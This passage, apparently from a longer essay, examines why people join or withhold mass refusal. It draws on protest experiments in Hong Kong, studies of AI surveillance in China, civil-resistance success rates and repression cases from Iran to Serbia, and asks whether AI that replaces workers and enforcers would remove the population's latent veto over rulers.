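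Olson's reasoning implies that people who expect a large turnout have less reason to join a protest, because it can succeed without them, while Granovetter's implies that they have more. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested these predictions in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), using the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July. They also wanted to measure people's beliefs before a protest, because researchers had mostly studied movements that were already large and successful.

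A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow participants they thought were planning to. The true figure was 17 percent. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger turnout, and students who had guessed too high expected a smaller one. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone. The percentages they report imply these numbers:

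| Students' original guess | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. This contradicts the threshold model, in which expecting a bigger crowd can make people more likely to join but never less likely.

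Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the result rests on the self-reported choices of a few dozen people. But the effect appeared separately in both groups. The most obvious sources of error would also have pushed the result in the opposite direction, since students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a big turnout as a sign of a good cause, would have been more likely to say they had marched after hearing that others planned to. Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Students may have marched to secure a minimum turnout, and so felt less needed if they expected others to come. They may have expected the government to crack down on a larger march. Or marching in a small crowd may have shown their friends more clearly where they stood.

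Experiments elsewhere have given mixed results. Hensel, Hermle and colleagues, in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, found that canvassers for a large European party did less after learning that their peers were doing more than they had thought. Anselm Hager and his co-authors studied two right-wing rallies in Germany and the counter-rallies. Right-wing activists were less inclined to go if they expected a larger turnout from their own side, while left-wing activists were more inclined to.

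*Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) suggests one reason people obey even when they would gain from refusing together. In its model, a person's decision to join depends on whether a larger turnout makes one more person more likely to tip the result. Suppose a protest needs about 10,000 people. Someone who expects 500 has no reason to go, but might go if they hear that 9,900 are coming. If the expected number then rises to 50,000, the same person can stay at home again.

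The Hong Kong result may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a dictatorship. Cantoni and colleagues attribute it partly to a long-running movement and a government that still protected rights of association and expression. They think people are more likely to want others beside them in a single confrontation that will end with the ruler's fall or the movement's destruction. Hong Kong has since become more repressive. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), police arrested eight people, including a journalist who was filming, in September 2026 over the commemoration of a 2019 incident at a metro station. After such arrests, people considering the next commemoration would probably want others to turn out first.

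### How movements change the terms

Scholars of civil resistance reply that Olson and Tullock treat the conditions people face as fixed, although organisers work to change them. Movements make refusing less risky by choosing actions that are hard to punish. In 1983, Chileans who opposed General Pinochet banged pots in their own homes at an agreed hour, which also let them hear how many neighbours agreed. Strike funds reduce the income people lose by striking, and lawyers on call reduce the harm from an arrest.

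Movements also reward individuals who take part with friendship and respect, and penalise those who don't, as when neighbours treat strikebreakers with contempt. A union ballot lets workers choose to strike without committing to walk out alone, because the strike goes ahead only if a majority votes for it.

An experiment in Hong Kong provides some support for this reply. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020) found that students who were indirectly paid to attend one protest were more likely to attend another a year later, though their political beliefs had not changed. The effect was concentrated among students whose classmates had received the same offer, so the most likely explanation is that they had made friends in the movement or strengthened existing friendships.

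Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, cite earlier research that movements with deep roots in a community and wide personal networks are better at mobilising people and more likely to succeed. This supports the reply to Olson that organised people can overcome the collective action problem. It also supports Mann's view that people obey because they lack the collective organisation to do otherwise.

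One difficulty with this reply is that somebody has to build the organisation, which itself takes effort and risk for a shared benefit. The first organisers often have strong convictions or already belong to another organisation, such as the Black churches behind the American civil rights movement. A government may be able to monitor these existing organisations even if it can't monitor everyone.

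### What AI surveillance does to each term

AI surveillance most directly affects how much a person can expect to lose by refusing. Suppose the police can arrest and punish 500 people after a protest, and each punishment is equivalent to losing 10,000. In a crowd of 1,000, each person has a one-in-two chance of arrest, so the expected loss is 5,000. In a crowd of 100,000, it is 50. Sharp likewise said that enforcement weakens as disobedience spreads.

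Facial recognition could break this link between numbers and safety if punishment is also automatic. Suppose cameras identify everyone present and a computer deducts a fine of 1,000 from each person's bank account. Each person then loses the same amount whether the crowd is large or small. Granovetter's thresholds depend on the expected penalty falling as others join, so a person who would have followed 5,000 others may now stay home however many people join. If officers still have to find and arrest each person, the old limit on arrests applies, although the police can take their time and pick the 500 people who matter most.

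Targeting the right people also reduces the movement's chance of success. In the crowd of 100, detaining the one person with a threshold of 0 keeps the other 99 quiet. A small rise in risk that moves every threshold up by one has the same effect, because then nobody is willing to start. Police have always tried to find the instigators, but they needed informers. Language models can now help them by reading through what people write. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had disrupted the misuse of Claude models for intelligence work by a suspected operation aligned with the Chinese government.

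Private rewards can work for the ruler too. A government can use the same data that identify protesters to find someone who stayed loyal under pressure, and give that person's child a university place. Expectations about others also matter, and automated censorship affects them because people who never see a protest can't learn that others share their anger.

In Tullock's calculation of whether a person will join a protest, the benefit of success is the only term that surveillance may shift in the protesters' favour. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo analysis, suggests that people who know they are under surveillance trust their institutions less, which may create some of the discontent that surveillance is meant to contain. This seems plausible, but by Tullock's reasoning a stronger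 grievance makes little difference unless the personal risks and burdens of protesting also fall.

### Surveillance and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the first systematic evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest. It combines records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. After unrest, local police bought more of these systems and more high-resolution cameras.

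The police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and fewer cameras would be misleading. The researchers instead used weather that makes unrest more likely wherever it occurs. They found that this weather had a smaller effect in places where the police had already accumulated more facial-recognition AI. AI that other parts of local government had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the policing mattered and not just local wealth or technical sophistication.

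Agencies that bought more of these systems later hired fewer police officers and shifted towards skilled desk staff. A government that polices this way still depends on enforcers, but on somewhat fewer of them. Beraja and colleagues describe AI as one component of China's coercive capacity and don't attribute the country's stability mainly to it. Their measure of unrest comes from news coverage, so it could miss protests that local officials kept out of the news.

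Carrozza and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that recorded dissent in China kept rising while the state built one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems. In 2022, months of protest against the COVID lockdowns ended in open criticism of the national leadership, despite heavy censorship. They cite the *China Dissent Monitor 2025*, in which Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 5,343 events in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024.

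The count has since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) logged 846 events between April and June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports 948 events for July to September, a fall of 33 percent. Freedom House attributes much of the decline to censorship. In February 2026, regulators ordered social media platforms to remove or hide posts that "incite negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the available evidence fell by about as much as the count, the number of protests may hardly have changed.

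We therefore can't tell from the figures whether surveillance is working, but they show that the government can quickly make protest much harder to see. Hiding a protest may do as much as preventing it to stop the kind of cascade Kuran describes.

The kind of protest also matters, because people who can protest in small groups over their own pay may still have no way to refuse together as a nation. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of the events and homeowners 27 percent. More than half of the workers' protests came from construction sites, where unpaid wages are a common grievance. In October, nine building workers in Shantou climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand their pay. Olson would have expected them to act. If each is owed 10,000 and raises the chance of getting it by five percentage points, the expected gain is 500, well above a cost of 50.

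The Chinese government seems to treat protests and civil society groups differently. Civicus Monitor's *China* reports that protests take place but are quickly repressed, and that the authorities have shut down critical civil society groups. Without an organisation to connect them, disputes over wages remain separate, which is roughly what Mann meant by outflanking.

China may also be an unusual case. Carrozza and colleagues note that its digital surveillance builds on decades of work by neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants. They think AI poses a greater danger in countries that have never had such a network, including some partial democracies, because their governments can now buy much of the surveillance capability ready-made. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning contracts from police in places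 with recent unrest.

### AI tools for movements

Opponents of a government can also use AI. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian report on a workshop at Harvard in December 2025, where organisers, engineers and social scientists discussed how to do so. AI can summarise what thousands of people told canvassers. Chatbots can answer supporters' questions and follow up to check that they did what they had planned. Organisers who had tried this were surprised at how well supporters responded, even when the supporters knew they were talking to a machine. A movement can also have a model play the government and look for weaknesses in the movement's plans.

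In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated newscasters to report on repression in 2024. This makes speaking out less risky because there is no human newscaster for the police to arrest.

Most of the other tools make organising easier, which helps with the problem of who builds the organisation. It is less clear whether they make anyone more willing to take a risk. Participants in the workshop agreed that AI could not replace personal relationships, and some feared that relying on it would weaken those relationships. If new volunteers no longer do the dull jobs, they may never become experienced organisers. Chenoweth and colleagues report participants' views, not measured effects, and the working group planned its first rigorous evaluation for the end of 2026.

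In theory, the most useful tool would let people make conditional pledges, such as to strike only if 100,000 others did the same, and would keep the pledges secret until that number was reached. This would solve Granovetter's problem of the missing second rioter and Kuran's problem of hidden opinions. But a government could flood the system with fake pledges, or seize it and obtain a list of everyone who had signed. AI makes it easy to fake supporters, so a large online count reassures people less than it once did.

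Governments also have advantages that better software does not remove. They can shut down the internet and demand data from phone companies. Movements depend on models that other people own, and some movements can't afford the best ones. AI may well help a movement that already has trusted members and a safe connection, but the people whom Mann described as outflanked have neither.

### Blocking refusal and making it harmless

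All the surveillance described so far blocks refusal by making it more dangerous or harder to coordinate, but the ruler still needs the people he is watching. The dissolution thesis concerns AI that does those people's work, which would make refusal harmless to the ruler even if everyone refused at once.

In the formula, blocking mostly raises C. If a million people refused together anyway, they would still win. Automation removes their chance of winning even if they refuse together.

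In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It had blocked almost all organised opposition for decades. When people did come out in large numbers, the government fell within weeks, partly because it still needed their work and the obedience of its own officials. A population that cannot refuse today may still have a latent veto, a capacity to stop the ruler. This can restrain him even while nobody uses it, because he has to keep paying for surveillance and worrying about what happens if it fails.

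Evidence that protest continues in China counts against the claim that AI has already blocked refusal there. But neither that evidence nor the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest shows what would happen to a government that no longer needed Chinese workers.

Surveillance could also help a ruler replace the people who work for him with machines. The early opposition that Jedlička thought possible would have to come while machines could do only part of the work, and surveillance would be most valuable to the ruler then. It would need to prevent opposition only until the machines could do the rest.

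## What violence achieves against people who refuse

Surveillance sometimes fails to prevent protest, and a ruler facing a hundred thousand people in the streets has to decide whether to shoot them. According to the consent theory, shooting will not save him for long, because he loses the labour of the people he kills, the survivors may refuse to cooperate out of anger, and he depends on soldiers who may refuse to fire. Realists, who think that force settles most political conflicts, reply that many rulers have shot their opponents and stayed in power until they died.

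The evidence suggests that force often defeats people who refuse, but its success depends on what the ruler needs from them and how long he can keep them afraid. The evidence does not show that force alone can hold a whole population. If force alone could, rulers would never have needed much cooperation, and the first premise of the dissolution thesis would be false.

### The realist case

Max Weber told students in 1919 that a politician cannot make a rule of turning the other cheek and has to "resist evil by force". *The Failure of Pacifism and the Success of Nonviolence* finds a related belief, that bad means sometimes lead to good ends, in thinkers as different as Locke, Marx, Hayek and Sartre.

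Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian and former pacifist, developed the realist argument in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). He thought individuals could be unselfish but groups hardly ever were. A class or nation would therefore not give up power just because someone had shown that its power was unjust, and only another power could force it to. But Niebuhr counted boycotts and strikes as forms of power. He pointed out that Gandhi's boycott of British cotton left children in Manchester short of food, and he recommended similar methods to black Americans, who were too few to win by arms. He also thought no state could hold together by coercion alone. He was criticizing people who believed nonviolence involved no coercion, which Sharp did not believe.

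George Orwell raised more specific doubts in a 1949 Partisan Review essay on Gandhi. He argued that Gandhi had succeeded because the British always let him get publicity, and he could not see how the same methods would work where opponents of the regime disappear in the middle of the night. Without a free press and a right of assembly, he argued, nobody can start a mass movement or even tell the ruler what the movement wants. Russians could practise civil disobedience only if they all happened to think of it at once, and judging by the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, Orwell thought even that would make no difference.

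The first part of this argument is the collective-action problem again. The last part is the stronger claim that a ruthless enough government can defeat a population that has already solved that problem.

In *Why violence works* (2013), the American political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg argues that people willing to use violence usually overcome people who aren't, and that usually only superior force can stop them. He cites the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who kept to their pacifist principles when Maori from Taranaki invaded in the nineteenth century. The invaders killed or enslaved most of them. Peaceful protesters in Libya and Syria were also no match for tanks in 2011.

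Ginsberg treats the famous successes of nonviolent protest as exceptions and explains them by force. East Germany's government fell because the Soviet Union would not let it use its security services. Pinochet lost a plebiscite in Chile, but only after an assassination attempt and five years of violent demonstrations. At Selma, Alabama, in 1965, Martin Luther King expected state troopers to attack his marchers in front of television cameras. Pictures of the attack helped bring federal officials into the South. Ginsberg concludes that the marchers won because their allies had more force than their enemies.

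These explanations are partly right, but anyone who accepts them concedes a lot. The marchers at Selma had no authority over federal officials, but got them to act by letting people see what the troopers did. If unarmed people can change how armed people use their weapons, knowing who has the weapons is not enough to predict who will win.

### What a ruler can take and what he has to bargain for

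Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, distinguished in *The Diplomacy of Violence* between what a country can take by force and what it can get only by making someone else choose to give it. With enough force, it can seize, expel, disarm, confine or exterminate regardless of what the other side wants. For anything else it has to bargain, which requires some common interest, even if only in avoiding damage to both sides.

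Schelling was writing about states, but he applied the idea to tyrants in a short 1960s essay on civilian defence. He thought the tyrant and his subjects were in roughly symmetrical positions, and he did not assume that either side would win. Organised and disciplined subjects can deny the tyrant most of what he wants from them, while he can use force to deny them almost everything they want. They can threaten him with idleness and chaos, but they would have to live in the chaos too.

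The German resistance to the occupation of the Ruhr shows how much such a contest can harm both sides. French and Belgian troops entered this industrial region in 1923 to collect unpaid war reparations. According to *The Literature of Nonviolent Resistance and Civilian-Based Defense*, strikes and obstruction by civilians and officials made the occupation so expensive that the troops eventually left without a net gain. But the German government gave way first, calling off the resistance after about eight months. It had been printing money to support the strikers, which helped to destroy the currency.

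Orwell's Ukrainian example also looks different in Schelling's terms. When Stalin forced Soviet peasants into collective farms in 1930, the secret police counted more than 13,000 disturbances in a year, and Stalin briefly retreated. Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the number of horses fell by about half. The state eventually won by taking the grain, and millions of people starved. Grain was what Stalin wanted most urgently, and armed men could carry it away. But he could not seize horses that the peasants had already killed, and Soviet farming took decades to recover.

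A ruler who wants nothing from a group has no reason to bargain with it, as in Wright's example of settlers in North America. *Nonviolence and the Extremely Ruthless Opponent* adds that brutality usually involves both this lack of need and a view of the victims as subhuman. In its example, the Vietnam War, the Vietnamese communists had nothing to withhold from the United States, but they could put pressure on its government indirectly through American draft resisters and disaffected soldiers, whom the government needed.

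If machines did the work that rulers now have to bargain for, Schelling's symmetry would disappear, because subjects could deny their ruler very little while he could still deny them nearly everything.

### Whether obedience at gunpoint is consent

Sharp can answer almost any example of successful terror, because he counts obedience from fear as consent. On his account, the terrorised population has consented, and its ruler still depends on it. This makes the theory impossible to refute, because a ruler's survival always counts as proof that his subjects consent, and his fall as proof that they have stopped.

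The alternative is to count people as consenting only if they would obey without the threat. The theory then makes a testable claim, and the evidence contradicts it. Germany governed occupied Poland for more than five years without most Poles consenting in this sense, and slave societies have lasted for centuries.

Ginsberg's position has a similar weakness. He says King's and Gandhi's methods were "far from nonviolent" because they were meant to provoke violence from the other side. If he classes a peaceful march as violence whenever it succeeds because it was attacked, no success of nonviolent action can be evidence against his position.

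This section drops the word "consent" and asks what happens when people refuse. A testable version of Sharp's theory is that if a large part of the population keeps refusing despite punishment, the ruler will fall or give way. Bahrain is one of the clearest cases against it. More than 100,000 people demonstrated there in early 2011, in a country of about 1.2 million. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, had found that no campaign since 1900 had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, but later listed Bahrain as one of two exceptions.

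Bahrain's monarchy could reject the demonstrators' demands. Its income came mainly from oil, foreigners did most of the country's work, and it recruited many of its police abroad. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to help. The king therefore did not depend on the people who were refusing to cooperate, which is the difficulty McGuinness raised with Randle.

### How often campaigns succeed

The best-known figures come from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. The overall rates barely changed, but the rates for the last decade were much lower.

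| Campaigns counted | Period | Nonviolent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Stephan's original list | 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| Chenoweth's extended list | 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| The last decade of that list | 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth observes that nonviolent campaigns now succeed four times as often as violent ones, up from twice as often. The ratio doubled only because both success rates fell while the gap between them, in percentage points, stayed about the same.

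Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, with which Chenoweth works, reports an even bleaker figure. Since 2010, mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases. The Lab does not explain how it calculated this figure, but it need not conflict with Chenoweth's. Chenoweth's larger list includes campaigns for independence, against foreign occupation or to remove a leader, and Chenoweth counts a campaign as a success if it achieves one of these aims within a year of its peak. By that definition, Egyptians succeeded in 2011 because President Mubarak fell. Judged by whether it brought lasting democracy, the same uprising would count as a defeat, since the army was back in power two years later. The Lab's figure may also include years after 2019.

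Chenoweth's extended list of campaigns is evidence against Ginsberg's claim that only force defeats force, since 61 percent of the violent campaigns failed, compared with 33 percent of the nonviolent ones. But the violent campaigns may have failed more often because they faced stronger governments. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after controlling for regime type, military capacity and repression, though statistical controls cannot capture everything that rebels know about their enemy. The failure of most violent campaigns also fits Ginsberg's broader view, because governments usually have more force than rebels.

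For the AI argument, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns matters more than how it compares with the rate for violent ones. About two-thirds of recent nonviolent campaigns have fallen short of outright success, so mass refusal is not a dependable check on rulers. It is still a very valuable one, because it removes about a third of the governments it is used against.

### Problems with the counts

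*The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) describes how one version of the data selects its cases. A campaign must seek to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win self-determination. It must mobilise at least 1,000 people in some year and have organisations that connect its activities over time. Violent campaigns must also cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

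These rules exclude movements that a government destroys before they reach 1,000 people, which are the ones Orwell was worried about. A government that is very good at repression may therefore not appear in the data at all. The success rate measures how campaigns fare once they have become large, not how often people in a police state are able to start one.

Coders may also record a feature as absent if no source mentions it in an otherwise well-documented campaign. This is reasonable for a massacre in a capital city, but less so for stone-throwing in a provincial town, and it could make campaigns look more peaceful than they were. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) argued that scholars had overlooked this kind of unarmed violence. They found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 nondemocracies between 1990 and 2004. This supports Ginsberg's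 point about Chile, although riots may also break out because a government is already weakening.

In 2011, the Syrian government fired on a largely peaceful movement, and the conflict became a civil war. If coders treat the later fighting as a separate violent campaign, they count part of the damage that repression did to the peaceful movement against armed campaigns.

The same difficulty affects comparisons of death tolls. Waging Nonviolence, summarising another of Chenoweth's studies, reports that governments carried out mass killings in 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 percent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. The difference suggests that peaceful methods protect people, but massacres may also have driven some peaceful movements to take up arms.

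### Why campaigns now fail more often

In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign had involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, but since 2010 it had involved only 1.3 percent. Movements also relied too much on demonstrations, which are easy to call on social media, and too little on strikes and other methods that put more pressure on a government.

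By 2025 the emphasis had changed. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) argued that the rise in failures must have a global cause, because armed movements and campaigns for limited reforms, such as higher wages, were also failing more often. This is a good argument, since too many street marches can't explain why guerrillas lose. Chenoweth now thinks governments have learned how movements win and have copied countermeasures from one another, including better ways to keep soldiers and police loyal.

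The two explanations may also overlap, since movements may be smaller because governments have become better at frightening people away. Holmberg compared nonviolent campaigns from 1945–1999 with those from 2000–2013 and concluded that the later ones were less successful at mobilising people and used their leverage over opponents less. Holmberg was a graduate student at the time, and the later period covers only 14 years. If the analysis is right, though, leverage was declining well before anyone could have replaced a workforce with AI.

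Waging Nonviolence reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. Since about a third of recent campaigns succeeded, at least about a quarter must have succeeded even though the government killed people. Holmberg cites Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that repression lowers the chance of success by 35 percent. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because governments repress hardest when they feel most threatened.

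### How fear works

Sharp insisted that punishment produces obedience only through fear, so people who lose their fear can't be ruled by punishment. The political scientist Lauren Young tested part of this in a 2019 study of 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the government had often beaten and sometimes killed its opponents. She randomly assigned some of them to an exercise that induced mild fear and others to a neutral one. The fear group was substantially less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical situations and in a real choice.

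The frightened participants became more pessimistic about the risks and prospects of dissent, and less willing to take any given risk, even though nothing about Zimbabwe's government had changed during the interview. In Tullock's formula for joining a revolt, fear would therefore lower a person's estimate of the chance of success as well as reflect the expected punishment. This supports Sharp's view that fear produces much of the obedience that people credit to force. But it also suggests that fear is hard to put aside by an act of will, since a short exercise changed the behaviour of people who already opposed the government. The experiment measured an immediate effect, and people who live with danger for years may become used to it or more cautious still.

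Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov (2019) studied a far longer period in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*. They compared eight decades of political behaviour in Ukrainian communities that had suffered more and less from the famine of 1932–34, which killed over three million people in Ukraine. While Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, the communities that had suffered most behaved more loyally towards it than others did. When that threat receded, they showed more opposition than the others.

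A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the same famine could have both effects. Suppose people oppose the government when their grievance exceeds the punishment they expect. A village that the famine spared has a grievance of 2 and would expect a punishment worth 4 if the government were certain to respond. A village that starved has a grievance of 6, but having seen what the government can do, it would expect a punishment of 10. If q is the chance that the government will respond, the balance in favour of opposition is

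2 − 4q in the spared village, and 6 − 10q in the starved village.

When q is 1, the balances are −2 and −4, so both villages obey, and the starved one has the stronger reason to. When q falls to 0.2, the balances are 1.2 and 4, so both oppose the government, the starved village more strongly. The starved village has the higher balance whenever q is below two-thirds.

Orwell was therefore right that terror could subdue Ukraine, at least while the state that had carried it out remained strong, but wrong if he thought it had ended resistance for good. Rozenas and Zhukov's results suggest that the will to resist survived for decades and passed to people born after the famine. An observer in 1950 could easily have concluded that force had destroyed it, because the villages were obedient.

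### When killing protesters backfires

Repression backfires when a government loses more support than it gains in fear. The outcomes of recent uprisings have no simple relation to the number of people killed. Young people led all the uprisings below except the Iranian one, and *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes most of them.

| Country | Deaths | What happened to the government |
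|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Hundreds, or up to 1,400 by a UN estimate | The prime minister fled |
| Kenya, 2024 and 2025 | Dozens each year | It survived, but withdrew a tax bill in 2024 |
| Nepal, 2025 | Dozens | The prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, 2025 | At least 22 by a UN count | The army took power |
| Morocco, 2025 | Three, with thousands of arrests | It survived |
| Tanzania, 2025 | More than 1,000 | It survived |
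| Iran, January 2026 | 3,117 by the government's count | It survived the protests |

Iran's protests began in late December 2025, when traders in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. The protests spread across the country and turned against the government. On 8 and 9 January the authorities cut off the internet, and security forces shot demonstrators in many cities. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitoring group, later confirmed about 7,000 deaths, more than twice the official number. Other estimates are much higher. The large protests stopped within days.

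Iran is strong evidence that mass killing can still end an uprising, even though governments have learned subtler methods. It is weaker evidence of how long the effect will last. Chenoweth's definition gives a campaign a year from its peak to succeed, and the Ukrainian evidence concerns decades. In Bangladesh, by contrast, anger at the July killings brought more people into the streets, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in August, once the army would no longer protect her.

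Publicity is one reason for such differences. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on mourners at a cemetery in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and one of the foreign journalists there smuggled out film of the shooting. Brian Martin, who has studied backfire, points out that Indonesian forces had killed far more people in earlier massacres with little international reaction, because hardly anyone outside the territory saw them. The film helped to build a worldwide movement for East Timor's independence. Orwell's argument about the press explains this case well, though the publicity came from smuggled film rather than the free press he thought necessary.

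The victims also have to look innocent to people whose support the government needs. Holmberg's review finds that repression is more likely to backfire when protesters stay nonviolent, because the government then can't plausibly claim to be protecting the public. It also helps if the movement had its own organisations and media before the killing started. In Nepal, rioters overran a peaceful march and burned down the parliament building, and the government fell anyway. Chenoweth and Cebul accept that violence can force change in the short term, but think it seldom leads to a stable democracy.

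Rulers know about backfire and try to avoid it. Chenoweth describes governments that jail a few people on charges such as terrorism or treason instead of shooting into a crowd. Myanmar's army used publicity to frighten people after its coup in 2021. It shut down the internet so that opponents could not organise, restored it after committing an atrocity so that news of the atrocity would spread, and then shut it down again.

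Repression works best against people whom the ruler doesn't need, whose deaths will not move anyone he does need, and who expect the threat to last. It is most likely to fail when he kills people in view of a public, an army or a foreign ally he depends on. Most rulers have also found it hard to keep a threat credible for decades. Wars, succession struggles and empty treasuries weaken them, and people with old grievances can then act on them, as Ukrainians did when Soviet power declined. If machines did the surveillance and punishment, such opportunities might come much less often.

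## The soldiers, police and officials who carry out coercion

Rulers who have had protesters shot and stayed in power had people willing to do the shooting. Koen Koch, a Dutch critic of civilian defence, thought a ruler could count on such people even after losing the public's support. In a 1984 article that Martin quotes, he objected that states have concentrated so much power in their own institutions that this loss would hardly weaken a ruler. A modern government has money, files, weapons and trained staff, and can keep using them long after most of its subjects have turned against it.

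Martin replied that Koch had misunderstood who can withdraw consent. Police officers, soldiers and officials run the machinery of the state, and Sharp counted them among the people whose consent a ruler needs. If they stop working, the state's files and weapons are useless to him.

This answers Koch's objection as he stated it, but it moves the ruler's weak point from the population to his enforcers. It also seems to assume that enforcers keep working because they support the ruler at least a little, though they might hate him and obey anyway.

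### How a ruler whom nobody supports can be obeyed

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought that a ruler needed his enforcers' support even if he needed nobody else's. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume argued that fear could not be the original source of a tyrant's power, because one man can do little by his own strength. The rest of his power depends on people believing in his authority or presuming that others do.

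Gregory Kavka uses that last possibility in *Rule by fear* (1983). Suppose three officers all hate the ruler. The first expects that if he disobeys, the ruler will order the other two to arrest him, and that they will do it because each expects the same treatment for refusing. All three are right about what the others would do, so they all obey, though none of them supports the ruler. This is the strongest reply to Martin, because Kavka accepts that the state consists of people who could refuse and still explains why they don't.

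In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, the economist Basu (2021) gives the everyday example of drivers who keep to the speed limit because they fear the traffic police. The police fine drivers because they fear their own superiors. Similarly, a commander is powerful because each soldier expects the other soldiers to obey him.

Basu also shows how little punishment a ruler may need. In his "Incarceration Game", ten million citizens want to depose a tyrant, and one million protesters would be enough. Each citizen values protesting at 100 and would lose 200 by going to jail, so a citizen stays at home if the chance of jail is at least one half. The tyrant has room for only ten prisoners. If he threatens to jail ten protesters at random, nobody is deterred. But if he threatens to jail the ten oldest protesters, the ten oldest citizens stay at home. The next ten are then the oldest who might protest,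 so they stay at home too. The same reasoning applies down to the youngest citizen, so nobody protests.

A ruler could tell ten colonels that he will shoot the most senior one who refuses an order. The most senior colonel obeys, then the second most senior, and so on down the list.

In Basu's model, the method is sure to work if everyone knows the order of punishment, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He adds that a tyrant may stop a revolt with much less shared knowledge, but that the method may fail against people with deep moral commitments. One senior colonel willing to be shot makes it safe for the other nine to refuse. The model also assumes that no one person's choice affects whether the revolt succeeds. That is reasonable for a citizen among ten million, but a colonel who commands a tenth of the army may well decide the outcome. If he and four others refuse together, the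 ruler may lose power before he can punish any of them.

Kavka's argument explains how obedience can continue better than how it begins. Three officers can fear one another only if they already expect orders to be followed, so Hume may be right that a tyrant first needs some real supporters, or an army that obeyed his predecessor. Few real governments rest on mutual fear alone, since most enforcers also get pay and status, and many believe in what they are doing.

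But people who refuse orders do have reason to fear their colleagues. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. His army went without him and fired on the protesters, and a military court sent him to prison for five years.

### When enforcers refuse together

If enforcers obey only because they expect one another to obey, the ruler has no loyalty to rely on when those expectations change. The enforcers of Kavka's tyrant therefore hold a latent veto over his rule, and they could use it suddenly, because the fear that kept each officer obedient no longer gives him a reason to stay once the others have left.

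Serbia came close to this in October 2000, when Slobodan Milošević tried to steal a presidential election and hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Belgrade. Chenoweth recounts that when the police were ordered to fire on the crowd outside parliament, they pretended not to hear. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies heard the order, saw that nobody was carrying it out, and realised they had won. Milošević conceded the next day. By pretending not to hear, an officer could refuse the order and still blame his radio if his colleagues started shooting. There had also been some coordination beforehand, when the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić met Milorad Ulemek, the commander of a feared special operations unit, and Ulemek agreed to keep it out of the way.

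Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar in September 2025. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, the corps that handles the army's personnel and technical services, said openly that they would refuse to shoot, called on other troops to do the same, and joined the crowds in the capital. Within three days, President Andry Rajoelina had fled and CAPSAT's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, had announced that he was taking power. CAPSAT is not an elite fighting unit, but other soldiers had good reason to believe it would refuse, because its mutiny in 2009 had helped bring Rajoelina to office.

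In both countries the enforcers used their veto after large protests, which suggests that subjects can influence them. But the enforcers held the veto and could use it for their own purposes. In Madagascar a colonel became president, which the protesters had not asked for. In 2003 Ulemek organised the murder of Đinđić, who was by then Serbia's prime minister.

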